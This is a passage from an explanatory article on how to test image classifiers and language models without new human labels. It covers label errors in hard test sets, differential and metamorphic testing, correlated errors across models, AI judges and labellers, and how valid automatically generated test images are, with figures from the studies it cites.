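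The curve also fails on some new images, this time by predicting too few wrong labels. On ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of 10,000 images, it predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 networks would have wrong labels, but human relabelling showed that 67% did. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its exact size. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction, and Guo hasn't yet released the code or the results for individual images.

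### Checking the images that remain

Builders may clean up the inputs that pass a screen before publishing them, and a replay of the screen doesn't show the effect of that step. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear images of single objects after the screen. In Guo's study, one annotator judged 200 of the published images without seeing any network's answers. Of the 140 the annotator could decide on, 10% had wrong labels (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That rate is no higher than in ImageNet itself, so the published test set shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels.

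This evidence is thin. The annotator marked the other 60 images as unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of them have wrong labels. The annotator also missed 4 of 14 known errors in a separate check. Volkov and colleagues looked instead at images on which two very different networks agree with each other but not with the label. They estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 images, or 5.8%, have wrong labels, which is compatible with Guo's 10%. Their estimate assumes that the two networks make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images, which is doubtful because the ImageNet-A images were chosen for their difficulty.

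ImageNet-Hard's answer key was worse, although its builders had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those that Guo could check had no correct answer in the key. On the images that do contain an ImageNet class, correcting the key raised the best network's score by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. But 26% of the network's failures became passes and 13% of its passes became failures, so more than one result in six changed. The old key gives nearly the right score, but someone using it to study the network's failures would often be looking at images the network had classified correctly.

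Builders can avoid much of this by checking the labels of the images they select before they publish the test set. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks had missed and kept the 444 that, according to both relabelings, show the labelled class and no other. The labels of these verified images are much more reliable, and the images are still hard. Networks not used in the screening averaged 44% on them, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the whole validation set.

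## Judging outputs without a new human answer

Checking labels makes them more reliable, but someone still has to look at every image, and the labels don't cover images collected later. Testers can judge outputs without asking a person for each answer by comparing several networks' outputs on the same input, comparing one network's outputs on related inputs, or having another AI model supply the answer.

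### Comparing several networks

Differential testing means running several systems on one input and treating disagreement as a sign of failure. If one network calls a photograph a car and another calls it a face, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester knows this without a label. Testers had long used the method on compilers, the programs that translate source code for a computer. Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks. Their tool, DeepXplore, changes an image until the networks disagree:

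1. Take an unlabelled seed input, such as a photograph of a red car, that all the networks assign to the same class.
2. Pick one network at random. The search tries to change this network's answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel how much a slight increase in its value would raise the score defined below.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the change stays realistic. Under the lighting constraint, for example, all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount.
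5. Change the image by one step in that direction and run the networks again.
6. Repeat until the chosen network disagrees with the others, then save the image and move on to the next seed.

This procedure is called gradient ascent. Training uses similar calculations, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas DeepXplore adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone. The score it tries to raise is

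Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x), where

- x is the current version of the image,
- c is the class that all networks gave the seed,
- Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c,
- j is the network picked in step 2, and the sum covers all the others,
- fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, which the tool includes to raise neuron coverage,
- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester chooses.

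Suppose three networks each give the red car a probability of 0.9 of being a car, and λ₁ is 1. Ignoring the neuron term, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the image lowers the chosen network's probability to 0.3 and the other two networks' probabilities to 0.8, the score rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3.

Other constraints imitate an object covering part of the lens or specks of dirt on it. To keep Android apps working, the tool may add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions, but may not remove any.

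Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks and used 2,000 seeds per network.

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

On a laptop, the tool took about a second on average to find a disagreement. The networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The numbers also aren't an estimate of the failure rate, because the tool searches specifically for inputs that cause disagreements, and a disagreement is not a failure confirmed by a person.

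The networks must do the same task but differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with slightly altered copies of itself. When certain layers of the copy each had one extra filter (a group of neurons that detects one pattern), the search for an input on which the two networks disagreed took about 70 steps on average. When their training sets differed by only one image out of 60,000, the search found no such input in 1,000 steps.

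Differential testing can also help find label errors. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on correct labels and another on a copy of the data in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. They generated images that the first network classified as nines and the second as ones, then searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. But the method used a network trained on clean labels, which a tester who suspects label errors usually doesn't have.

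### When all the networks make the same mistake

Suppose a tester runs three classifiers on three photographs of stop signs partly covered in snow.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop sign | stop sign | billboard | A disagreement, with the majority right |
| 2 | billboard | billboard | stop sign | A disagreement, with the majority wrong |
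| 3 | billboard | billboard | billboard | Nothing unusual |

For the second photograph, a majority vote would mark the only correct network as wrong. For the third, all three networks are wrong and the test reports no error. If the tester used the third photograph as a seed for DeepXplore, the search might eventually alter it so that one network answered correctly, and the vote would count that answer as the error.

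How often all three networks give the same wrong answer depends on whether they fail independently. If each fails on 2% of 10,000 images and the failures are independent, the expected number of images on which all three fail is 10,000 × 0.02³, or 0.08. If instead all three give the same wrong answer on the same 100 images, comparing their outputs misses half of each network's 200 failures, and repeating the comparison does not reveal them.

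Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't find an error that all the networks share. They consider such errors unlikely in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. They also used the networks' majority vote to label 100 generated digit images, then retrained the networks on them. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with randomly selected or adversarial images, so the votes were right often enough to be useful for training, but a test needs more reliable answers.

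### Independently written programs

Engineers had also assumed that separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Some proposed writing two versions of a critical program, running both on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the correct answers. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption.

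Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

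Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

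The experiment doesn't show how many of these failures a comparison would have missed, because each program produced 241 results per input and two programs could fail on the same input by getting different results wrong. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim the finding applied to all software. Supporters of writing several versions attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had argued only that the approach might improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

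### Correlated errors among AI models

Neural networks have more in common than those programs did, because developers often train them on the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

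Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Comparing the most accurate models may therefore be less informative. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement on a benchmark of Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best of the 15 alone was right on 90.5%.

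These results favour differential testing more than voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them failed on only 1.6%, while the best model failed on 9.5%. In at least 83% of the best model's failures (7.9% of the questions), another model was therefore right, and comparing their answers would have revealed a disagreement. But someone who knows Colombian law would still have to decide which model was right. With 15 models, the tester would also see many disagreements in which the best model was correct.

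Shared errors are common in image analysis too. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten kinds of network that classify the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary photograph. In one training run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of which belonged to two classes. Seven or more networks misclassified 30% of the pixels that at least one network got wrong.

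Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that accept images had to follow a path in a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance can't explain this, because there are so many possible lists.

Some inputs on which every network fails are also hard for people. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network to diagnose skin conditions from magnified photographs. All five failed on the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been spread at random, all five would have failed together on about three images at most.

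Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They didn't know the official labels. Their agreement with the labels, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for the easy images but only 0.08 for the difficult ones. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

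Across both groups, the dermatologists had trouble with 18 images that were blurred or of poor quality. Some of the images that all the networks got wrong may therefore not be valid inputs, and others may have wrong labels. Even when the image is usable and the label is right, a doctor looking at it can make the same mistake as the networks, and only additional evidence, such as a tissue sample, will settle the diagnosis.

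The main tasks left to people in differential testing are choosing systems that don't all share the same weaknesses and judging the disagreements. Judging can be quick. At 20 seconds per image, one person can check 2,000 disagreements in about 11 hours. If a network fails on 2% of ordinary images, labelling 2,000 random ones in the same time would reveal about 40 failures.

### Comparing a network with itself

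A tester with only one network can compare its outputs on related inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. In 1998, T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed using such relations to test programs.

A standard example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits and a tester wants to check its result for x = 1.234. She doesn't know the correct digits, but she can also run the program on π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one is wrong.

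A test can compare two results without requiring them to be equal. If someone searches a booking site for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, the second list should contain only hotels from the first. A tester can check this without knowing how many hotels Sydney has.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than matching a correct answer. A program that returns 0 for every number satisfies the sine relation, as does one that calculates the square of the cosine by mistake. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would catch the squared cosine but not the program that always returns 0.

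### A steering network in the rain

DeepTest, which Tian, Pei and colleagues published in 2018, applied this idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. It adds artificial rain or fog to a frame, blurs the frame, or changes its brightness. A road still bends the same way in the rain, so the steering angle should stay about the same. DeepTest found thousands of violations of this rule in three networks from a public self-driving competition.

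"About the same" needs a number. If the tester demanded identical angles, almost every frame would fail, because even a harmless change to the pixels shifts the output slightly. DeepTest bases its tolerance on the errors the network already makes on unchanged frames. A changed frame passes if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ·MSE, where

- θ̂ is the angle that the human driver chose for the original frame,
- θₜ is the network's angle for the changed frame,
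- MSE is the network's average squared error on the original frames,
- λ is a factor that the tester chooses.

Suppose the MSE is 9, a typical error of 3 degrees. With λ = 5, the squared deviation from the driver may be at most 45, so the limit is √45, or about 6.7 degrees. If the driver steered 2 degrees to the left and the network steers 10 degrees to the left in the rain, the deviation is 8 degrees and the frame counts as a failure. With λ = 10, the limit rises to about 9.5 degrees and the same output passes.

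There is no correct value of λ, because lowering it produces more false alarms and raising it hides more failures. The rule also permits larger deviations for worse networks. If the typical error is 6 degrees instead of 3, the permitted deviation with λ = 5 doubles to 13.4 degrees. A tester could instead set a fixed limit based on how far the car can drift before it leaves its lane, but that limit would depend on the car's speed and the width of the road.

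DeepTest's rule still uses the human driver's angles, but nobody has to supply a new one for each changed frame. A tester without recorded angles can compare the network's outputs for the original and changed frames directly, but then a consistently wrong network passes. Suppose the road bends left and a driver would steer 20 degrees to the left, while the network steers 5 degrees to the right in dry weather and 6 degrees to the right in the rain. The two outputs differ by only one degree, so the direct comparison misses an error that a comparison with the driver's angle would catch.

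A relation can also be false for some inputs. If the tester mirrors an image of an empty bend, the network should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction. This relation fails at a roundabout. Where people drive on the right, a car must turn right to enter, even if the image is mirrored. The test would therefore fail a network that follows the traffic rules and pass one that ignores them. Added rain can cause a similar problem if it hides the lane markings or creates a puddle that a careful driver would avoid.

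Language models can suggest relations, so testers don't have to think of them all. In 2023, Luu, Liu and Chen asked ChatGPT to propose some for several programs. Some of its suggestions were new and correct, but most were vague or wrong, particularly for programs that nobody had tested this way before. ChatGPT has improved since then and may now succeed more often, but a wrong relation still does more damage than a wrong label. If a tester applies the mirror rule to 10,000 frames, every frame that shows a roundabout may produce a false alarm.

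People must therefore decide which relations hold, for which inputs, and how much deviation to allow. They also have to check the reported violations, because a violation shows that the two outputs are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

### Models that supply the label

Many current models can name what is in a photograph, so a tester could use one to write expected outputs. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the answers of five such models with human labels for 31,250 ImageNet images from 625 classes. They left out most wild animals, which are hard to tell apart without expert knowledge. GPT-4o, the best of the five, matched 76.4% of the original labels and 82.4% of the corrected ones.

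A network's score against the original labels therefore understates its accuracy as a labeller, but GPT-4o's 82.4% is still too low for an answer key. Excluding images that show none of the classes, the original labels contradict the corrected ones on 9.5% of images, and GPT-4o's answers contradict them on 17.6%. Replacing the original labels with GPT-4o's answers would have nearly doubled the number of errors. The newer GPT-5.4 did no better in the later relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, which also included the wild animals.

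How often a model agrees with the original label depends heavily on how the tester asks. Kisel and colleagues tried several question formats with GPT-4o on 625 images. It picked the original label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random classes, 90.7% when they were three classes that another network often confused with the label, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. A high agreement rate on easy multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that a model can label images on its own.

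For 36 of those images, the original label was wrong and only one class was correct. When GPT-4o could choose among the wrong label, the correct label and two random classes, it chose the correct label only 52% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can easily accept a plausible wrong label.

Models also give answers that aren't on the list. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of the images, even though the instructions listed every permitted class. One model answered "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues had a program replace each such answer with the class closest in meaning, which raised GPT-4o's score by about one percentage point. An unlisted answer can also be a sign that the image shows none of the classes. Such answers made up 16.4% of GPT-4o's answers for those images, but only 3.4% for images with a single, correctly labelled object.

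The annotators' review of difficult images showed that GPT-4o was more useful for finding doubtful labels. They saw its answer among four anonymous suggestions, one of which was their own earlier label. After they revised their labels, GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the 2,972 reviewed images rose from 34% to 55%, although its answers had not changed. Much of the earlier disagreement came from the annotators' labels, so a low agreement rate doesn't always mean the model is wrong.

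### Models that judge the output

A judge model assesses another model's output, so the input doesn't need a label in advance. This is particularly useful for conversations and long texts, where many answers can be acceptable. A judge can agree closely with people, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in the Bloom study, but the researchers had first refined the scoring instructions.

A judge model that makes the same mistakes as the tested model will accept wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

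The table shows how this happens with 100 questions and a judge that is right on 80 of them. In the same study, two models agreed 60% of the time on average when both were wrong, and the table uses that figure. The other numbers are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 77 |
| Only the tested model right | 5 | 13 |
| Only the judge right | 15 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
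| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 3 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 74% | 81% |

The true difference between the two models is 20 percentage points, but the judge's scores differ by only seven. A judge can't credit a right answer to a question that it gets wrong itself, so using an older model to test a better new one is risky. A judge may do better with a written answer or detailed scoring instructions (a rubric), but somebody has to write those.

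Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors against correct answers separately for every model it assesses. In the example, people checking a random sample of the weaker model's answers would find the judge's score about four points too high and could subtract the difference. This corrects the average score but not the judge's verdicts on individual answers they haven't checked.

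As with label errors, checking only the apparent failures is not enough. Someone who reads only the weaker model's 26 rejected answers will miss the nine wrong answers among the 74 that passed.

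## Generating inputs automatically: when the answer changes with the image

A tester who adds artificial rain to a road image assumes that the correct answer stays the same. Test generators, which produce new inputs automatically, rely on the same assumption for many other changes. A typical generator takes a seed input whose correct class the tester knows, modifies it until the network's answer changes, and reports a failure.

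A reported failure may not be a real one. For example, a generator might alter a handwritten five until the network answers "six". If the altered image is a grey smudge, it is not a valid input. If the lower curve of the five has closed into a loop, the image now shows a six and the network is right. A real failure therefore requires a valid image that still has the same correct answer as its seed, a property called label preservation.

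### Three ways to change an image

Some generators change the pixels directly. DLFuzz, for example, adds faint noise to the seed. Many tools of this kind limit how much each pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and none may change by more than 8, a person who saw a pizza in the seed will still see one in the altered image.

The limit also restricts which failures a tool can find. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. To expose this fault, a tester has to turn a clear sky into a cloudy one, which changes many pixels by far more than 8. Dunn and colleagues built faults of this kind into networks and report that existing methods could not find them.

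The tool Feature Perturbations uses a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers (its code) into an image. It has the model generate an image of a chosen class, such as pizza, and adjusts the values that the model's early layers compute. These layers tend to control large features such as an object's shape and position, so the result can look quite different from any photograph in the dataset. Sinvad, a similar tool, adds a random amount to one number in the code.

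The tester assumes that a small change to the model's internal numbers preserves the label, but such a change can alter the picture a lot. In earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues, people judged that about 80% of the generated tests still had the seed's label. The researchers consider this enough to reveal faults, but it means about one in five reported failures may be a false alarm.

A third approach is to change a structured description of the image. DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control the curves, and redraws the digit. This can change the digit's shape in ways that faint noise can't, and the label should stay correct if the points move only slightly. However, somebody has to design a description that suits the task.

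### Five generators and 220 assessors

For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella asked people to judge the output of these four tools and of DeepXplore, which they modified to look for a wrong answer from one network instead of a disagreement among several. Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures, except DeepJanus, which produced no ImageNet pictures because the researchers found no effective way to describe such complex images. The digits and house numbers were all meant to show a five, and the ImageNet pictures a pizza. The networks classified every image as something else, so the tools counted all of them as failures.

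Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk and had two of them assess each image. For a digit or house number, the assessors chose one of the ten digits or answered that the image showed none. For an ImageNet picture, they chose between "pizza", the network's answer, another real object and no real object. The researchers left out images when the two assessors disagreed about validity.

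In the table, "label kept" is a share of the valid images only.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad (generative model) | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
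| Feature Perturbations (generative model) | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus (curves) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Sinvad's house numbers show how far validity and label preservation can diverge:

1. Sinvad reported 100 failures.
2. The assessors agreed on 74 of these images and judged 67 of the 74 (about 90%) to be valid.
3. About 6 of the 67 valid images (9%) still showed a five.

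Only about 6 of the 74 images (8%) were therefore failures of the kind that Sinvad reported. In the other valid images, people no longer saw a 5. One of them looked like a 1, so the network was right if it answered "1" but wrong if it answered "3". The tester needs a new human label for such an image to know whether the network failed.

Generative models are prone to this problem because they have learned what digits look like. An altered code tends to produce a clear picture of a different digit rather than a smudge. DeepXplore more often ruined the image. Its lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black, because it doesn't limit the total change from many small steps. Riccio and Tonella suggest capping the total distance from the seed.

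Some labels may also have been lost because the house numbers are hard to read. They are small, blurred and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet just half of its valid house numbers kept their label, compared with 99% of its handwritten digits.

The ImageNet results are less reliable because the samples are small. Sinvad's 83% is five images out of six. Offering "pizza" as one of only four options may also have made it easier for assessors to see a pizza. To make these images, the researchers had replaced Sinvad's original generative model with BigGAN, which can generate detailed photographs. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, later tried without success to adapt the original model to ImageNet.

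### Why the automatic checks accepted every ImageNet picture

Invalid images waste developers' time and can raise neuron coverage without testing anything useful. Researchers have therefore written programs that check validity. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They work roughly as follows:

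1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the network being tested.
2. Run a generated image through it and measure how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. Autoencoders usually rebuild familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly.
3. Reject the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

SelfOracle sets the threshold to reject only a chosen share of ordinary images, one in 10,000 in this study. DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the task, and it uses the threshold that best separates them from the training images.

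Both programs accepted all 80 generated ImageNet pictures, including six that the assessors had judged invalid. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges, colours and textures, so it can rebuild a meaningless patchwork about as well as a photograph of a pizza. For DAIV, the researchers used photographs of celebrities as the images that don't belong. The autoencoder rebuilt many of these well too, so no threshold separated the two collections effectively.

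This weakness doesn't show in the programs' accuracy figures. On ImageNet, their results matched the assessors' judgments for 87% of pictures, averaged across the generators. But a program that accepted every picture would have done equally well, because most of the pictures were valid.

The programs made the opposite mistake with DeepJanus's house numbers, rejecting all the images that the assessors had agreed were valid. These house numbers were black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. The assessors agreed on 76 of the images and judged 46 of them valid. DAIV rejected all 76, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which the assessors had judged invalid.

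Across all tasks and generators, the two programs agreed with people 78% of the time. But the programs measure only how closely an image resembles the training data, so they can't detect a changed label. Both accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, although the assessors agreed that at least 68 of them were invalid or no longer showed a five.

### Pictures from diffusion models

Image generation has improved greatly since these tools appeared. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, use one to alter existing images:

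1. A captioning model describes the image, for example as a grey car on a foggy street.
2. A language model lists details that can change without affecting the correct answer, such as the car's colour and the weather.
3. The language model proposes alternatives, such as red and snowy.
4. It writes a new caption that includes some of these changes.
5. A diffusion model generates a picture from the new caption. It follows the edges in the original image so that objects stay in the same place.

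To check the results, the researchers showed each picture in a sample to five Mechanical Turk workers and counted a verdict only if at least four agreed. Of 300 random ImageNet pictures, 299 (99.7%) kept their label. But testers mainly need to know about the pictures a network gets wrong. In a separate sample of 100 pictures that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, the workers judged only 82.7% valid.

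These two results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the generated pictures. If 17.3% of the misclassified pictures were invalid, at least 9% of all the pictures must be invalid (0.53 × 0.173), and a random sample of 300 should contain about 28 invalid pictures instead of one. The workers answered two types of question, which may explain part of the gap. The share of misclassified pictures that were valid, 82.7%, is more relevant to a tester deciding how many reported failures to believe.

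Street scenes are more difficult because the expected output gives a class for every pixel. Baresi and colleagues altered computer-generated scenes and had workers check 100 of them. Among the pictures on which the workers agreed, roads remained in 98.9%, and vehicles remained in all 24 that originally had them. Pedestrians remained in only 11 of 13 (84.6%). With so few pictures, the true share could be from about 55% to 98%.

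If the diffusion model paints over a pedestrian, a network that correctly finds nobody there is marked wrong. The tested network misclassified pedestrians 34 percentage points more often on the altered scenes than on the originals, and missing people may explain part of the increase. The share of pavement it classified correctly also fell, from 97% to 38%, but the workers had checked only roads, vehicles and pedestrians, so some of the pavement may have disappeared too.

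### Starting from noise

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that uses a diffusion model to generate a picture of a requested class from random noise, so it doesn't need an existing photograph. HyNeA then adjusts a small additional network that steers the diffusion model, until the tested network gives a chosen wrong answer. A penalty on pixel differences keeps the new picture close to the first version.

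HyNeA generated 100 pictures for each of three ImageNet classifiers, and every picture changed the classifier's answer. To check whether people still saw the original class, the researchers collected 20 usable questionnaires, each covering ten of 20 HyNeA pictures. On average, respondents confirmed the original class 78.7% of the time for HyNeA's pictures, compared with 28.7% for Mimicry, an older type of generator, and 46.3% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool. The GIFTbench figure comes from only four pictures. Agreement among respondents was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.34.

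HyNeA's starting pictures need checking too, because the tool uses the network it is about to test to confirm that each one shows the requested class. If the diffusion model produces a stingray when asked for an electric ray, and the network classifies it as an electric ray, the tool accepts a starting picture with the wrong label. Weissl and colleagues also generated faces and street scenes, but people assessed only the ImageNet pictures.

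### More typical images, less variety

Testers can also make generated images more reliable by keeping them closer to what is typical. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried this with StyleGAN2, an older kind of generative model that doesn't use diffusion. They moved each code towards the average code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where

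- w is the original code and w′ the new one,
- w̄ is the average code,
- ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses.

With ψ = 1, the code stays the same. With ψ = 0.6, it keeps only 60% of its distance from the average.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 generated MNIST digits that had changed the classifier's answer. Two assessors judged whether each was a valid example of its original class, which covers both validity and label preservation. They accepted 11 of the 25 (44%) without the adjustment and 20 (80%) with ψ = 0.6. They accepted 17 with ψ = 0.5, but a difference of three images could easily be due to chance. The number accepted rose from 13 to 17 for small colour photographs, while for pictures of clothing it was already 23 without the adjustment, which left little room for improvement.

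The accepted digits also became more alike. At ψ = 0.6, a standard measure of the visual difference between them was about a fifth lower than without the adjustment. A tester looking for unusual failures may therefore lose some of the images most likely to reveal them. Merabishvili and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to diffusion models.

### Asking people only about doubtful images

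People can save time by checking only the images that a program can't confidently judge. SmartInside AI, a company whose networks look for defects in infrastructure such as power lines, wanted to know how well they would work in Canadian weather. It started with 847 photographs from South Korea and used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three intensities, producing 7,623 new images. In some, heavy snow hid the equipment completely. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) used 6,493 of the new images to evaluate a method that combines a program with human checks. Only 54.2% of those images were valid.

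The method, HiL-TV, works as follows:

1. People label a random part of the images, for example 10%, as valid or invalid.
2. A program calculates 13 measures of how each altered image differs from its original. It uses them and the human labels to train a simple classifier.
3. The classifier judges the remaining images. The program accepts a verdict only if the classifier's confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.
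4. People label a batch of the images that are still undecided.
5. The program retrains the classifier with all the verdicts so far and repeats steps 3 and 4 until no images are left.

Ghobari and colleagues also tried the method on 1,574 small photographs of cars and other things from a public dataset. The table's overall accuracy includes the images that people labelled, and the experiment treats those labels as correct. The last column therefore gives the error rate for the program's own verdicts, calculated from the other two percentages.

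| Images | Share labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the program's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Public dataset | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| Public dataset | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

At 96% accuracy, people would check about 1,270 power-line images instead of 6,493. The reduction is much smaller for the public dataset, where 99% accuracy requires people to check more than four fifths of the images.

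These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers used stored labels instead of human answers, so nobody made mistakes during the loop. They also ran 720 configurations on each dataset and used the known answers to find the best ones. A team with new images doesn't have those answers, so it may choose a worse configuration.

### Less labelling, more checking

Generators can reduce the number of images people must check to find each failure. If a network fails on 2% of ordinary images, a tester has to label 50 of them on average to find one failure. Even with Sinvad's house numbers, where only 6 of 74 reported failures were real, finding one takes about 12 checks. With ResNet18's errors on DILLEMA's pictures, it takes 1.2 checks. Each check can also be quicker than writing a label. In the timings Bearman and colleagues used, deciding whether one given class is present takes one second,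 while checking for all 20 classes takes 20 seconds.

However, the tools usually report only images that change the network's answer. If a tool turns a five into a six and the network still answers "five", the network is wrong, but the tool counts the answer as correct and doesn't report the image.

Checking also saves less time when the expected output is detailed. A worker can see at a glance that a street scene still contains a road. But to reuse the original label for every pixel, someone must confirm that the outlines of the kerb, cars and people haven't changed, which is much closer to the quality control that the MUSES images needed.

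Checking generated images for a specialist task requires expert knowledge of that task. The two people who first labelled the power-line images had about three hours of training, and the researchers discarded about 13% of the images because the two disagreed. The labellers could recognise blurred or unrealistic pictures, but neither could tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked after the diffusion model had added snow, so the company's experts had to review every image that both had accepted.

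## Spending a labelling budget: which inputs to label and when to stop

A team that collects or generates inputs automatically soon has more than it can pay people to label. Test selection means choosing which inputs to label, and the best choice depends on what the team wants to learn. To find failures, the team should label the inputs the network is most likely to get wrong. To estimate how often the network fails, the team needs to label a sample that represents the whole collection.

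### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Suppose a classifier has processed 1,000 images. It misclassified 30 of the 100 images on which it had low confidence and 18 of the other 900, on which it had high confidence. The true failure rate is 4.8%, but the tester doesn't know this and has the budget to label only 100 images.

| Images the tester labels | Failures found, on average | Share of labelled images that fail |
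|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| The 100 unsure images | 30 | 30% |
| 50 random unsure and 50 random confident images | 16 | 16% |

Labelling all the unsure images finds the most failures but makes the network look six times worse than it is. The mixed sample is biased too, but the tester can correct it by weighting each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection:

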